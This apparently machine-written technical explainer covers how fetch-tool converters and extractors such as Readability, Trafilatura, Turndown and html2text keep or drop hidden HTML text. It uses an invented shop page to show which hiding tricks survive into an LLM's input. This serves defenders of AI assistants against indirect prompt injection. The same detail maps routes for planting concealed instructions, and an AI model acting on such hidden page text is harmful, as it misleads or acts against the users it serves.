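# How HTML-to-Text and Markdown Converters Used by LLM Fetch Tools Treat Hidden Page Elements

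## How a web page becomes text for a language model

An AI assistant built on a large language model (LLM) works with text. When a user gives the assistant a web address or asks a question that needs current information, the assistant calls a fetch tool, which retrieves a page and returns its contents. The page arrives as HTML, the markup language of the web. Much of an HTML file is markup and code for menus, advertising and visitor tracking, so software usually converts it to plain text or Markdown before the model reads it. Markdown is a simple notation that marks a heading with a # and emphasis with asterisks. Conversion makes the page shorter and easier to read, but it discards most of the information about how the page looks on a screen.

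That loss matters because a page can contain text that no visitor sees. This text is usually innocent, such as a menu that opens on a click, a summary meant for search engines or a label for blind readers. But the same places can hold an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone puts in content a model reads for a user, hoping that the model will act on it. The instruction may be visible, but hiding it keeps the user from noticing it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to developers combining their own instructions and outside material in a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable boundary between them. The injection may slant an assistant's answer, and an assistant that can open pages and use tools may also take an action that nobody asked for or expose private information.

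In March 2023, the researcher Mark Riedl showed that white text on his own web page could lead Microsoft's Bing model to return false information about him. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of software for detecting hidden prompts, identifies this as the first known case of such a prompt.

### Tags, trees and stylesheets

An HTML file is a string of characters. Tags in angle brackets divide it into elements. For example, `<p>Delivery costs £5.</p>` is a paragraph element with one sentence inside. An opening tag can have attributes, each with a name and a value. In `<img src="van.jpg" alt="Our van">`, the `src` attribute gives the address of a picture and `alt` describes it. Authors can also leave comments between `<!--` and `-->`, which browsers do not display.

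A program has to parse a page before it can do much with it. The book chapter Leanpub's *Introduction* explains that parsing turns the string into a tree of nodes, the Document Object Model or DOM. Each element becomes a node, and the elements inside it become its children. Text becomes text nodes, comments become comment nodes, and attributes stay attached to their element. The delivery paragraph above becomes a `p` element with one text node under it, and the image becomes an element with two attributes and no text node. A converter typically walks this tree and copies out the text nodes, so whether it copies a sentence depends largely on the kind of node the sentence is in.

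The parser produces a tree without computing colours, sizes or positions, which depend on CSS, the styling language of the web. A stylesheet is a list of rules, each with a selector that picks out elements and declarations that set properties on them. For example, the rule `.old-offer { display: none }` removes every element of the class `old-offer` from the rendered page. An author can put rules in a separate file or in a `style` element inside the page. An author can also style a single element by writing declarations in its `style` attribute, which is called an inline style.

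When several declarations set the same property on an element, a procedure called the cascade determines which one applies. *The cascade and computed style*, from the documentation of turbohtml, a library that parses pages without a browser, gives the order of precedence. A declaration marked `!important` overrides an ordinary one. After that, an inline style overrides a rule with a selector, a more specific selector overrides a less specific one, and a later declaration overrides an earlier one. The element then inherits some properties from its parent, and the result is its computed style.

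Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, describes five steps a browser takes to display a page. It builds the DOM from the HTML, builds a second tree from the CSS, combines the two into a render tree, calculates the size and position of each item in that tree, and paints the pixels. The render tree leaves out script and metadata elements, along with anything set to `display: none`. web.dev's *Understand the critical path* adds a step before the render tree, in which JavaScript may alter the DOM or the styles. W3C's *CSS Display Module Level 4* (2024) defines the process formally. Every element and text node receives a computed value for every property, and each element then generates zero or more boxes. An element with `display: none` and all the elements inside it generate no boxes.

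Software without a browser can compute some of a page's styles. turbohtml applies the cascade to `style` elements and inline styles, but it does not fetch separate stylesheet files or include the default rules that browsers apply to every page. It also does not compute layout. A width of 50% stays 50%, because converting it to pixels would require a window size, font measurements and a box for every element. Even inside a browser, a programmer has to choose the right way to read styles. MDN's *Window*, a reference page for web developers, contrasts `getComputedStyle`, which takes in every active stylesheet, with `element.style`, which covers only styles set directly on the element.

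Browsers also give scripts two properties for copying text out of an element. `textContent` joins all the text nodes, while `innerText` returns the text as rendered. MDN's *HTMLElement* warns developers not to confuse the two. *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents*, a chapter of the HTML standard maintained by the group WHATWG, gives the procedure for `innerText`. The browser goes through the nodes and leaves out text whose computed visibility is not `visible` and text that has no layout box. A program without CSS stops at the first step and returns all the text inside the element, including any hidden text.

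### Three groups of hidden content

The first group, content that browsers never render, consists of comments, scripts, metadata and templates. The default stylesheet in WHATWG's *Living Standard* gives `display: none` to `head`, `meta`, `script`, `style`, `template`, `title` and several other elements. A `script` element can hold either a program or a block of data, such as product details in JSON for search engines, but WHATWG's *Scripting* states that the element "does not represent content for the user". A `template` holds a fragment of HTML for a script to copy later, and its contents are not its children in the DOM. Software can recognise nearly all of this group by node type or tag name, with no knowledge of styling.

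The `noscript` element holds fallback content for visitors whose browsers do not run scripts. When scripting is on, the parser treats this content as plain text and the browser does not display it; when scripting is off, the parser turns it into elements that appear on the page. Under the HTML standard, a fetch tool that runs no scripts is therefore an intended reader of the fallback, but the person who asked the question does not see it when viewing the page in an ordinary browser.

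The second group is ordinary page text that markup or styling hides, commonly through the `hidden` attribute, `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, the `hidden` attribute marks content that is not yet, or no longer, relevant to the page's current state, or that is there for other parts of the page to reuse. Closed dialog boxes and pop-up panels also have `display: none` by default until something opens them. Much of the text in this group can therefore be made visible with a click, and the fact that it is hidden is not evidence of bad intent. The standard tells authors to hide content with `hidden` rather than the `style` attribute, but browsers honour both.

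A filter that looks for these signals can also remove too much. Browsers implement `hidden` through a default style rule, which a page's own stylesheet can override, making the element visible. MDN's *visibility CSS property* explains that the browser does not draw an element with `visibility: hidden` but still leaves room for it, and that an element inside it can be made visible again. Deleting the outer element would then delete words that a visitor can read.

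In the third group the browser does render the text, and a person still cannot perceive it. Murray lists the usual methods:

- type in the same colour as the background
- type at a tiny or zero size
- an image stacked on top of the words
- a position thousands of pixels off the edge of the page
- a clipping area of zero size
- an opacity of zero
- a font whose characters are all blank

Under the HTML standard, being off-screen "does not mean the element is not being rendered". One of Cobalt's *getter tests*, a set of tests for browser software, requires `innerText` to return text with zero opacity. A browser's text function therefore returns much of the text hidden in these ways.

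Any threshold for what counts as imperceptible is also open to argument. Khodayari and colleagues counted type as hidden if it was one pixel or smaller, and colours as hidden if their contrast ratio was below 4.5. Web accessibility guidelines set that ratio as the minimum for normal text, so some pale grey small print would count as hidden while remaining legible. Murray had the opposite problem. His detector compared the text in a document with what optical character recognition could read from an image of it. The software could read nearly white letters on a white page that a person would miss, so he had to blur low-contrast areas first.

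Some text on a web page is written for people who cannot see the screen. A textbook from Kansas State University explains that screen readers speak an image's `alt` text aloud, and that a browser shows this text when it cannot load the image. Developers also write phrases only for screen readers, such as "opens in a new window" after a link. ally.js' *Hiding DOM elements* calls these phrases visually hidden, as opposed to completely hidden, because they are missing from the screen but present in the accessibility tree, the version of the page that a browser passes to assistive software. Developers usually hide them by shrinking the element to a pixel, clipping it or moving it off the edge of the screen. The same methods can also conceal an injected instruction, so styling alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A converter's developer has to choose whether its output should match what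 a sighted visitor sees or what a screen-reader user hears.

### The example page

An invented shop page makes these differences easier to follow. A visitor sees a heading, a photograph of a van and the sentence "Delivery costs £5." The HTML also contains the words "Delivery is free" in eleven other places, each with a letter after it so that one can tell which copies survive conversion. The code for the visible sentence and four of the copies is short:

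```html
<p>Delivery costs £5.</p>
<!-- Delivery is free (A) -->
<p style="display:none">Delivery is free (E)</p>
<p class="old-offer">Delivery is free (F)</p>
<p style="color:#ffffff">Delivery is free (I)</p>
```

Item F looks like any other paragraph. The rule that hides it, `.old-offer { display: none }`, is in a separate file, `shop.css`. Item I has white type, but the page does not set a background colour. The background is white only because browsers default to white.

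| Item | Where the words are | Group | What software needs to detect the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An HTML comment | Never rendered | The type of node |
| B | A JSON data block in a `script` element in the page body | Never rendered | The tag name |
| C | The `content` attribute of the `meta` description | Never rendered | The tag name |
| D | A paragraph inside `noscript` | Never rendered while scripting is on | The tag name, and whether the visitor's browser runs scripts |
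| E | A paragraph with inline `display:none` | Suppressed | The inline style |
| F | A paragraph whose class has `display: none` in `shop.css` | Suppressed | The separate stylesheet and the cascade |
| G | A paragraph with the `hidden` attribute | Suppressed | The attribute, and any rule that overrides it |
| H | A paragraph with inline `visibility:hidden` | Suppressed | The inline style |
| I | A paragraph in white type on the white page | Imperceptible | The text colour and whatever lies behind it |
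| J | A paragraph with inline `font-size:1px` | Imperceptible | The inline style and a threshold for legible type |
| K | The `alt` attribute of the van photograph | Legitimate alternative text | The attribute, and a decision whether to keep it |

With scripting on, `textContent` for the page body returns eight of the eleven copies (B, D, E, F, G, H, I and J), while `innerText` returns only I and J. Neither returns A, C or K, because comments and attributes are not text nodes.

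The eleven copies contain a false statement about the price but no instructions, so a model that repeated one would mislead a customer without any prompt injection. An attacker could put an instruction in the same places, and the converter would treat it the same way.

### From the request to the model

A fetch tool first sends a request to the shop's server, which replies with headers containing technical information, followed by the HTML. Headers can also contain prose. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems in header fields with names like `X-AI` and `X-LLM`. A tool that keeps only the HTML loses this text. It also doesn't receive `shop.css` unless it makes a second request. Without that file, the tool still has item F but lacks the evidence that F is hidden.

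Some tools then load the page in a headless browser, which is a browser without a window, and let the page's scripts run. Scripts can add text to the page or remove it. If the browser also loads the stylesheets, it has the computed styles and layout, so this is the natural step for detecting item F or comparing item I with its background. A browser takes extra time and computing power, and many pages are readable without one, so a tool may skip this step and use the HTML as the server sent it.

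The next step is parsing (a browser will already have done it), which removes little text but changes the form in which it reaches the later steps. Item A becomes a comment node, C and K stay inside attributes, and D becomes either a real paragraph or raw text, depending on whether the parser has scripting enabled.

The tool may then run an article extractor, which tries to keep the article and discard menus, sidebars and footers. Examples include Readability, the library behind Firefox's reading view, and the Python library Trafilatura. Discarding these areas also removes any hidden text in them, whether or not the extractor checks styling. A hidden paragraph between two visible ones in the article stays unless the extractor has a rule that removes it. Whole-page converters such as html2text and Turndown skip this step and turn all the HTML they receive into text or Markdown.

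During conversion, the software writes out the text nodes and drops the tags. It usually drops comments and scripts too, depending on the program. Item K may come through, because Markdown has its own notation for an image and its description: `![Delivery is free (K)](van.jpg)`. The `style`, `class` and `hidden` attributes disappear with the tags. Khodayari and colleagues observe that plain text "flattens the injected instruction into ordinary content". A hidden-text filter, which removes elements it judges invisible, therefore has to run before or during conversion, while the tags and attributes still exist. Tools that give the model HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page keep more evidence of what was hidden, though HTML makes the input longer.

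A developer can combine separate libraries to perform these steps or use a reader service, which is hosted and takes a web address and returns the page as text or Markdown. The fetch tool is everything between the assistant's call and the text it receives, including any filter and any summary that a second model writes.

Most tools also limit how much text they return. They cut by position, regardless of whether the text is visible, so a hidden sentence near the top of a page can be kept while the visible terms of sale at the bottom are lost.

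Suppose the shop page goes through a converter that drops comments, scripts, metadata and attributes but ignores styling, and whose parser has scripting off. The model receives eight lines that look alike, first "Delivery costs £5." and then seven separate lines, D to J, stating that delivery is free.

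## What the code of article extractors removes

An article extractor would drop some of those seven lines, though often for reasons largely unrelated to visibility. *Trafilatura* (Barbaresi, 2021) presents the library of that name as a tool for people who build large text collections. Readability serves people who want to read an article without its surroundings. Both libraries are older than the 2023 hidden prompt that Murray identifies as the first, and their code treats hidden text as one kind of clutter among many.

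Readability and Trafilatura also change from release to release. The Readability code discussed here includes the changes that Mozilla's *Changelog* lists for version 0.6.0, dated 3 March 2025. The Trafilatura code is from version 2.0.0 or later, because it has the type hints that NewReleases' *adbar/trafilatura v2.0.0* lists among that version's changes. The results for the example page come from reading this code, not from measurement.

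### Readability's visibility test

Readability works on a DOM that the calling program supplies. In a browser, this is the page's own DOM. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, has no DOM, so Mozilla's instructions use jsdom, a library that builds one from HTML.

Readability first deletes every `script` and `noscript` element, which disposes of items B and D. Before that it copies some metadata out of JSON blocks that describe an article, and it saves an image from a `noscript` element if the element contains nothing else and follows a placeholder image. It also deletes `style` elements. Then it goes through the remaining elements one by one. Each has to meet four conditions, and if it fails any of them, Readability deletes it along with everything inside it:

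- `node.style.display != "none"`: the inline style does not set `display` to `none`. Item E fails.
- `node.style.visibility != "hidden"`: the inline style does not set `visibility` to `hidden`. Item H fails.
- `!node.hasAttribute("hidden")`: the element has no `hidden` attribute, whatever its value. Item G fails.
- `node.getAttribute("aria-hidden") != "true"`: the page does not mark the element as hidden from screen readers. An element that fails this condition still passes if its class name contains `fallback-image`.

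The `aria-hidden` attribute removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen, so this condition deletes some text that a sighted visitor can read. The exception covers mathematical formulas on Wikimedia sites, which use images of that class. A separate check removes elements with both `role="dialog"` and `aria-modal="true"`, such as cookie notices.

When an element fails a condition, Readability removes everything inside it, including a visible phrase inside a `visibility: hidden` container. It also removes FAQ answers that the page hides with inline `display: none` until someone clicks.

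Readability's test for `visibility: hidden` has worked only since version 0.5.0 (December 2023), whose release notes list a fix for it. Mozilla's code for the companion function `isProbablyReaderable`, which estimates whether a page contains an article, still lacks this test. A Ruby port, *Readability::Readerable*, deliberately reproduces the omission, and its documentation mentions it. The omission doesn't affect the extracted text because the function returns only yes or no, but a developer who reused its shorter test as a hidden-text filter would let item H through.

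The first two conditions also pass automatically if an element has no `style` object. According to a comment in the code, this is for SVG and MathML, the markup for drawings and formulas. But if a DOM library does not implement `style`, every element passes both conditions, and items E and H would not be removed.

### Why a stylesheet rule goes unnoticed

Item F meets all four conditions, because its paragraph has only a class name and a typical Node.js program never downloads `shop.css`. In an earlier version of its instructions, Mozilla advised developers to avoid fetching remote resources when building the DOM, so that the page cannot run its own scripts.

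Running Readability in a headless browser is not enough to detect that item F is hidden. The browser computes `display: none` for the item, but Readability reads only the inline style and never calls `getComputedStyle`.

Firefox replaces the companion function's visibility test with a check that an element's rendered width and height are both above zero, but it uses this check only to decide whether to offer its reading view. The check would catch item F, which has no box, but would miss items I and J, which take up space on the page. Readability's main parser doesn't accept a different visibility test, so a developer who wants to use computed styles has to delete the hidden elements before calling Readability.

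Mozilla's developers met the same gap in 2015, when a bug report, *hide the visually-hidden class of elements in reader view*, described superfluous text in the reading view of a New York Times article. The newspaper had given the text the class `visually-hidden` and hidden it with its own stylesheet, which the reading view does not apply. One developer suggested matching the extracted text to the original page and removing whatever was hidden there. The team chose a simpler fix and added rules to the reading view's stylesheet that hide five common class names: `visually-hidden`, `visuallyhidden`, `hidden`, `invisible` and `sr-only`. These rules work in Firefox, but not in programs that use Readability alone. By default, Readability also strips class names from its output, so a later step cannot apply the same rules.

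Other extractors have used rendering information. Project Ratio's *go domdistiller* explains that the original DOM Distiller, the extractor in Google's Chromium browser project, does not count elements hidden from display as content. Project Ratio, which studies how people produce and consume news, had been running DOM Distiller and Readability in headless Chrome and found this "unbearably slow", so it had DOM Distiller rewritten in Go. It lists the checks that depend on rendering among the new version's limitations. Chromium has since moved closer to Mozilla's approach, and its DOM Distiller component now uses a modified copy of Readability for Reader Mode, according to Chromium's *Modded Readability.js*.

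### How Readability chooses the article

Readability discards most text for being outside the article. On its first pass it deletes elements whose class or `id` contains a word such as `sidebar`, `footer`, `menu`, `related` or `comment`. This first list does not include the word `hidden`. Readability keeps such an element if its class or `id` also contains a word such as `article`, `content` or `main`, as in `sidebar-content`. It also deletes elements whose `role` attribute marks them as a menu, navigation, a dialog or complementary material.

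Then the scoring begins. Readability takes paragraphs, sections, table cells, preformatted text and the smaller headings, ignores any with fewer than 25 characters, and gives each of the rest a score:

score = 1 + (number of commas + 1) + min(⌊characters / 100⌋, 3)

A paragraph of 230 characters with two commas scores 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The paragraph's parent element gets all 6 points, the grandparent gets half, and the next three ancestors get a sixth, a ninth and a twelfth.

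Each container also starts with a base score, such as 5 for a `div` or −3 for a list. Readability adds 25 points if the container's class contains a word such as `article`, `post` or `text`, and subtracts 25 if it contains a word from a negative list, which does include `hidden`. It scores the `id` in the same way. It then reduces each container's score in proportion to how much of its text is in links, which lowers the scores of menus and lists of related stories. The container with the highest score becomes the core of the article.

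The scoring uses `textContent`, so words that a stylesheet hides count as much as visible ones. A hidden paragraph of 420 characters with nine commas would score 14, more than twice the score of the visible paragraph above. A hidden block with enough such text could outscore the real article and replace it in the output.

Readability's penalty for the word `hidden` applies only to containers and large headings, so `<p class="hidden">` inside the article stays. A `div` of class `hidden` with two paragraphs in it has a negative weight, and Readability deletes it when it tidies the article. But if the `div` contains only one paragraph or a single run of text, Readability has already replaced it with a plain paragraph. This removes the class along with the `div`, so the penalty no longer applies. A class such as `hidden-text` has no net penalty either, because it matches both lists and the two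 weights cancel out.

Under these rules, a hidden sentence's position matters more than its styling. Suppose item F is in the middle of a long article. Its paragraph is too short to score any points, but Readability still includes it because it moves the whole highest-scoring container into the result. The later cleanup doesn't remove short paragraphs that contain text.

In a sidebar, the same paragraph would have to pass the checks on class names and `role`. The sidebar would then have to be inside the winning container or score well enough to be added to it. Readability deletes any `aside` inside the winning container when it tidies the article. It doesn't delete an `aside` added from outside the container at this step, because it has already turned that element into a `div`.

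Readability can also keep text next to the winning container. It adds a neighbouring block that scores at least 10 points and at least a fifth of the winner's score. It also adds a neighbouring paragraph of more than 80 characters if little of its text is in links. It adds a shorter paragraph if it has no links and contains a full stop at the end or before a space. Readability would therefore leave out "Delivery is free (F)", which has no full stop, but would include it if one were added.

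When the result has fewer than 500 characters, Readability restores the page and tries again with looser rules. It first stops deleting elements by class name and role, then stops weighting class names, and then stops the conditional cleanup that removes suspicious blocks. If all four attempts fall short, it returns the longest result. The four visibility conditions apply on every attempt, but sidebars and readers' comments can come back on a short page, along with any hidden text in them that those conditions don't cover.

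The last step strips `style` attributes and most class names from the article, so item I loses its white colour and item J loses its one-pixel type. Some tools pass Readability's HTML to a Markdown converter. In those tools, a hidden-text filter has to run before Readability, because afterwards it would have no styling left to examine.

### The example page in Readability

The example page is too short for the scoring to have any effect. Its visible sentence has 18 characters and each copy has 20, so no paragraph reaches the minimum of 25. Readability finds no candidate for the article and falls back on the whole body. It makes all four attempts because the text never reaches 500 characters. The plain text it returns contains the visible sentence and items F, I and J.

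Readability returns several fields besides the plain text, and some of the remaining copies are in those. Item C, the page description, becomes the `excerpt`. If the JSON block in item B had described an article instead of a product, its description would have been used instead. The HTML version of the article still contains item K, the photograph's `alt` text, and item A, an HTML comment, because no step removes comments. A fetch tool that passes on only the plain text leaves out A, C and K, but one that also prints the excerpt above the article includes C.

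The same fallback can bypass the visibility test. If a page hides its entire `body` with an inline style until its scripts have finished loading, the `body` fails the test and Readability detaches it from the document. That leaves no elements to examine and therefore no candidate, so Readability takes everything that was in the `body` without testing any of it. Items E, G and H would then remain in the output too.

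### Trafilatura

Trafilatura works on the HTML without a browser, so it has no computed styles either. It first cleans the page using two lists of tags, described in Trafilatura's *Settings and customization*. It deletes elements on one list along with their content, and `aside` is on that list by default. For elements on the other list, it removes the tags but keeps the text. Developers can change both lists.

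It then searches for the article using XPath, a notation for selecting elements in a tree by their tag, attributes or position. For example, `//*[@hidden]` selects every element with a `hidden` attribute. Trafilatura's main module tries a series of expressions for the article's container and stops at the first one that yields usable content. In a test from *kawat-xpath 0.1.2*, a Rust version of these expressions, the page has an `article` element followed by a `div` of class `post`, and the program should match only the `article`.

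Inside the container, Trafilatura deletes whatever matches its discard expressions. It applies one set of expressions in every mode and another, aimed at teasers for other stories, in every mode except recall, which is meant to capture the whole article at the risk of including some clutter. Precision mode, which is meant to produce clean text at the risk of losing some of the article, adds a further set. In every mode, the library also makes two passes to remove blocks, lists and paragraphs that consist largely of links.

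Trafilatura's main module has no visibility test like Readability's, so any filtering of hidden elements depends on the discard expressions in `xpaths.py`. These expressions can match a `hidden` attribute or certain characters in a `style` attribute, so whether items E, G and H are removed depends on the patterns in the installed version. No expression can detect the effect of `shop.css` on item F. Items I and J would need patterns for a particular colour or type size. Trafilatura clears the attributes of any paragraph that passes this stage, so a hidden sentence then looks the same as a visible one.

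Trafilatura's *Core functions* documents an option, `prune_xpath`, that lets developers delete elements matching their own patterns before extraction starts. The expression `//*[@hidden or contains(@style, "display:none")]` would remove items E and G, but it would miss `display: none` written with a space because it matches the exact characters in the style attribute. Readability handles both spellings when its DOM library parses inline styles, because it then reads the parsed value.

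Like Readability, Trafilatura becomes less strict when it finds too little text. If the paragraphs contain fewer than 750 characters (250 in precision mode), it also accepts text placed directly in `div` elements. If the result is still under 250 characters, it searches the whole document for paragraphs, quotations, code and tables, including those outside the container it chose. This search applies the discard expressions again, but it can still return a hidden paragraph from anywhere on the page if none of them match it. Recall mode widens the search to every `div` and list.

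Trafilatura may also use jusText and readability-lxml, which its readme lists as fallbacks for the main text. It applies `prune_xpath`, makes backup copies of the page, and then cleans the original. A pattern in `prune_xpath` therefore also applies to the copies, but the cleaning lists do not.

A developer can also call two simpler functions directly. `baseline` collects paragraphs, JSON metadata or both, so it can return text from a script block that the main extractor would never use. `html2txt` is a last resort that, according to Trafilatura's usage guide, can output all the text in the HTML without considering its context, so the result will probably include hidden paragraphs.

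In Trafilatura's documentation, "comments" means readers' comments under an article, which the library can optionally extract. It finds the comment section, extracts the text, and removes the section from the page so that the article does not include it. The extractor goes through elements only, so it skips HTML comments such as item A whether or not the caller wants readers' comments.

On the example page, Trafilatura finds far fewer than 250 characters, so it searches the whole document for paragraphs. It keeps items F, I and J unless a discard expression matches their class or style. The search does not cover headings, so a short page can lose its visible heading and keep a hidden sentence. Item K appears only if the caller asks for images, in which case Trafilatura keeps the image's `alt` text and `title` attribute.

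| Item | Readability 0.6.0 | Trafilatura 2.0.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| A, HTML comment | Not in the text; stays in the HTML output as a comment | Drops it |
| B, JSON block | Drops it | Not in the main text; `baseline` can read JSON metadata |
| C, page description | Not in the text; returns it as the excerpt | Not in the main text |
| D, `noscript` | Drops it | Depends on the cleaning list |
| E, inline `display:none` | Drops it | Depends on the discard expressions |
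| F, rule in `shop.css` | Keeps it | Very likely keeps it |
| G, `hidden` attribute | Drops it | Depends on the discard expressions |
| H, inline `visibility:hidden` | Drops it | Depends on the discard expressions |
| I, white type | Keeps it | Very likely keeps it |
| J, one-pixel type | Keeps it | Very likely keeps it |
| K, `alt` text | Not in the text; stays in the HTML output | Drops it unless the caller asks for images |

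### A longer list of signals

Some newer extractors check for more than Readability does. The Rust library *decruft 0.1.4* checks for the same inline styles and attributes, plus `opacity:0`, the class `hidden` and the `inert` attribute, which makes part of a page unresponsive to the user. The removal list in *decruft 0.1.3* also includes the class `invisible`. On this page, decruft would remove items E, G and H and keep F, I and J, as Readability does. The class rules help with pages that use common names for hidden elements, but `old-offer` isn't one of those names.

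decruft is also more careful about what it deletes. It leaves a hidden element alone if the main content is inside it, so a page that hides its whole `body` while loading does not cause the failure described for Readability.

### What extraction benchmarks measure

According to its readme, Trafilatura consistently outperforms other open-source tools. Such comparisons usually rely on precision, the share of the extracted text that belongs to the article, and recall, the share of the article that the tool extracted. Neither score counts hidden text separately, so a hidden instruction that ends up in the output lowers precision in the same way as a leftover menu item.

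A hidden instruction also barely affects the score. If a tool extracts a 600-word article perfectly but adds a hidden instruction of 15 words, its precision falls from 100% to 97.6%. Leftover picture captions could easily lower it as much. Even that small penalty depends on how the benchmark's creators prepared the correct answer. The hidden sentence counts as an error if they copied the article from a rendered page. But if they marked up the HTML source, they may have included the sentence without noticing that it was invisible, and a tool that removed it would have lower recall.

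## What the code of whole-page converters removes

A whole-page converter outputs all the text it receives, except where it has a rule to remove a type of node or a particular tag. It does not look for the article, so it cannot lose a hidden sentence by discarding the sidebar around it. Most converters have few removal rules because their developers wanted readable output and concentrated on headings, lists, links and tables.

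Turndown, a JavaScript library that turns HTML into Markdown, has a typical design. Alibaba Cloud's *Turndown 源码分析* reproduces the library's main source file with notes in Chinese. One short function goes through the children of a node in order. It copies the text of each text node and puts a backslash before characters that have a meaning in Markdown. For each element, it first converts the contents and then passes the result to the rule for that tag. The rule for `p` adds blank lines, and the rule for `em` adds an underscore at each end. If a tag has no rule, Turndown returns the text inside it.

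html2text, a Python library, produces similar Markdown without building a tree. The code of version 2025.4.15, in Debian's *\_\_init\_\_.py*, is a set of functions that Python's built-in HTML parser calls as it reads the page from start to end. One function handles opening tags, another handles closing tags, and another handles text. The first two pass everything to a long function that tests the tag's name and prints the matching Markdown.

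### Why comments disappear and styled text stays

Neither Turndown nor html2text needs any code to remove comments. The DOM gives each kind of node a number, and Turndown's function has branches only for text nodes (type 3) and elements (type 1). Comments are type 8, so item A adds nothing to the output. Python's parser can call a function for comments, but html2text doesn't define one, and the parser's own version does nothing.

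Beautiful Soup, a Python library for parsing HTML, treats a comment as a special kind of string. The code in pymdtools' *Program Listing for File markdownify.py* checks for that kind and writes the comment out between `<!--` and `-->`. A program that copied every string without this check would print the comment's words as ordinary text.

The check can also fail. In an older version of textract, a Python tool that extracts text from many types of file, the function `_visible` rejects strings that start with `<!--`. But Beautiful Soup stores only the words between the comment markers, which is why pymdtools has to add the markers back. The function would therefore probably treat Item A as visible.

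By contrast, html2text and Turndown treat item E like any other paragraph. When html2text reaches the opening tag, the parser supplies the name `p` and all the attributes, including `style="display:none"`. By default, however, html2text uses attributes only for a few purposes, such as link addresses, images and the first number of a list. The parser then passes the paragraph's text in a separate call without attributes, and html2text prints it. In Turndown, the style is still attached to the node when the paragraph rule runs, but the rule selects paragraphs by tag name alone. Neither library builds the layout boxes that `display: none` removes in a browser.

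### Tags that converters drop by name

Many converters drop scripts and styles by using a list of tag names in place of the browser's default `display: none` rule. Bynens points out in *Displaying hidden elements like &lt;head&gt; using CSS* that a page can override that rule and display its metadata. Few pages have a reason to do that, so the tag name is a good guide to whether these elements are hidden. Items E to J are all paragraphs, so their tag name doesn't indicate whether they are hidden.

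html2text silences `head`, `style` and `script`. It keeps a counter called `quiet`, adds one at each of these opening tags, subtracts one at each closing tag, and prints text only while the counter is zero. On a tidy page this removes item B, along with the page title and any CSS.

If a page has a `<head>` tag but leaves out both `</head>` and `<body>`, the counter stays at one and html2text omits the page's text. HTML allows authors to leave out both tags, and browsers fill them in. html2text resets the counter at a `body` tag because, according to a comment in the code, some sites never close the head.

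Browsers ignore a stray `</script>` in the body, but in html2text it lowers the counter to −1, which also suppresses output, so the visible text after it is lost. The next script raises the counter to zero, so html2text prints the script's contents. html2text keeps dropping text and printing scripts this way until it reaches another `body` tag, usually the closing one at the end of the page.

Beautiful Soup is a parser, but developers often use its `get_text` method as a converter. The method joins the strings in the tree. It used to include scripts, and a comment in textract's code gives this as the reason for not using it. Since version 4.9.0, released in 2020, Beautiful Soup has not treated the contents of `script`, `style` and `template` as text if lxml or Python's built-in parser produced the tree. By default, `get_text` adds no line breaks, so a hidden sentence can run straight on from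 a visible one. The documentation of Inscriptis, a Python converter, shows a two-item list coming out as `firstsecond` for the same reason.

markdownify builds Markdown from a Beautiful Soup tree. GitHub's *Releases* includes "ignore script and style content" in a list of its changes, and Safety, a service that tracks Python packages, places this change in version 0.12.0. Earlier versions printed both.

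markdownify's `strip` option is easy to misread. In the example on PyPI, the index of Python packages, `strip=['a']` turns a link into the bare word "GitHub". Stripping a tag therefore removes its markup and keeps its text. A developer who passes `strip=['script']` as a precaution gets the opposite of what they wanted. markdownify drops a script by converting it to an empty string, and `strip` turns off conversion for the tags it lists, so the code inside the script comes back as text. The `convert` option, which limits conversion to the tags it names, has the same effect if `script` is not among them.

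Microsoft's MarkItDown, which converts office files, PDFs and web pages to Markdown for language models, uses Beautiful Soup to delete `script` and `style` elements. It then passes the page's body to a modified version of markdownify. The modifications affect links and embedded images, among other things, but none checks whether an element is visible. The npm package html-to-text also starts from the body. Its parser assigns `script` and `style` elements their own types, and the package processes only text and ordinary elements, so it skips scripts, styles and comments.

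By default, Turndown removes no elements unless the developer tells it to, and it outputs the text of any element it doesn't recognise, according to npm's *Turndown*, the documentation for version 7.2.0. It doesn't recognise scripts, so item B comes through with the rest of its JSON. The CSS in any `style` element comes through too. A model could then receive both the old offer and the rule that hides `.old-offer`, but without the class name on the offer that links it to the rule.

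Turndown's default used to be different. The documentation for a release candidate, 4.0.0-rc.2, which the security company Socket dates to 24 November 2017, lists `head`, `link`, `meta`, `script` and `style` as elements that Turndown removes. An entry in the project's issue tracker from 20 December 2017 describes the present behaviour and suggests removing these elements by default. Good First Issue's *Keeping/removing metadata content elements (e.g. script, style, title)* (2017) shows the entry as still open.

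Developers who use Turndown therefore have to exclude scripts themselves. A web plugin for LM Studio, an application for running models on a personal computer, does this with one line that removes `script`, `style`, `noscript` and `template`. Without it, the converted text can contain long runs of compressed JavaScript between paragraphs. Fetch tools that cut long pages by position may then return the code and lose some of the visible text.

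html2text, Beautiful Soup, markdownify, MarkItDown, html-to-text and Turndown do not treat `noscript` specially, so all six print item D. In Turndown, the form of item D depends on the parser. With scripting on, the parser reads the contents of `noscript` as a single string, so the paragraph tags around the sentence appear in the output as text.

The libraries differ more on `template`. html2text does not build a tree and prints a template's text like any other text. Turndown should print nothing if the DOM follows the standard, because a template's contents are not among its children. `get_text` omits the text, but markdownify keeps it because it copies strings from the tree with its own code.

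Documentation can describe text as visible when the converter filters only by tag. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, which describes a fast text extractor, states that the tool extracts "all visible text nodes" in the body and skips only `script`, `style` and a few other generally invisible elements. Item E is visible by that definition. It would also pass textract's `_visible` function, which checks the name of the surrounding tag and ignores styling.

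### Text that comes from attributes

By default, markdownify, Turndown and html2text write item K in Markdown's image notation, though html2text puts a backslash before each round bracket in the description. html-to-text prints the description followed by the address in square brackets. `get_text` never reads attributes, so it drops K. Inscriptis also omits K unless the developer turns on `display_images`, which is off by default according to Inscriptis.

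html2text also prints two kinds of `title` attribute, which browsers usually show only while the mouse pointer is over the element. It puts a link's title in quotation marks after the address. For an abbreviation, it saves the title and prints it as a definition at the end of the output. Suppose the shop page contained this:

```html
<abbr title="Delivery is free">VAT</abbr>
```

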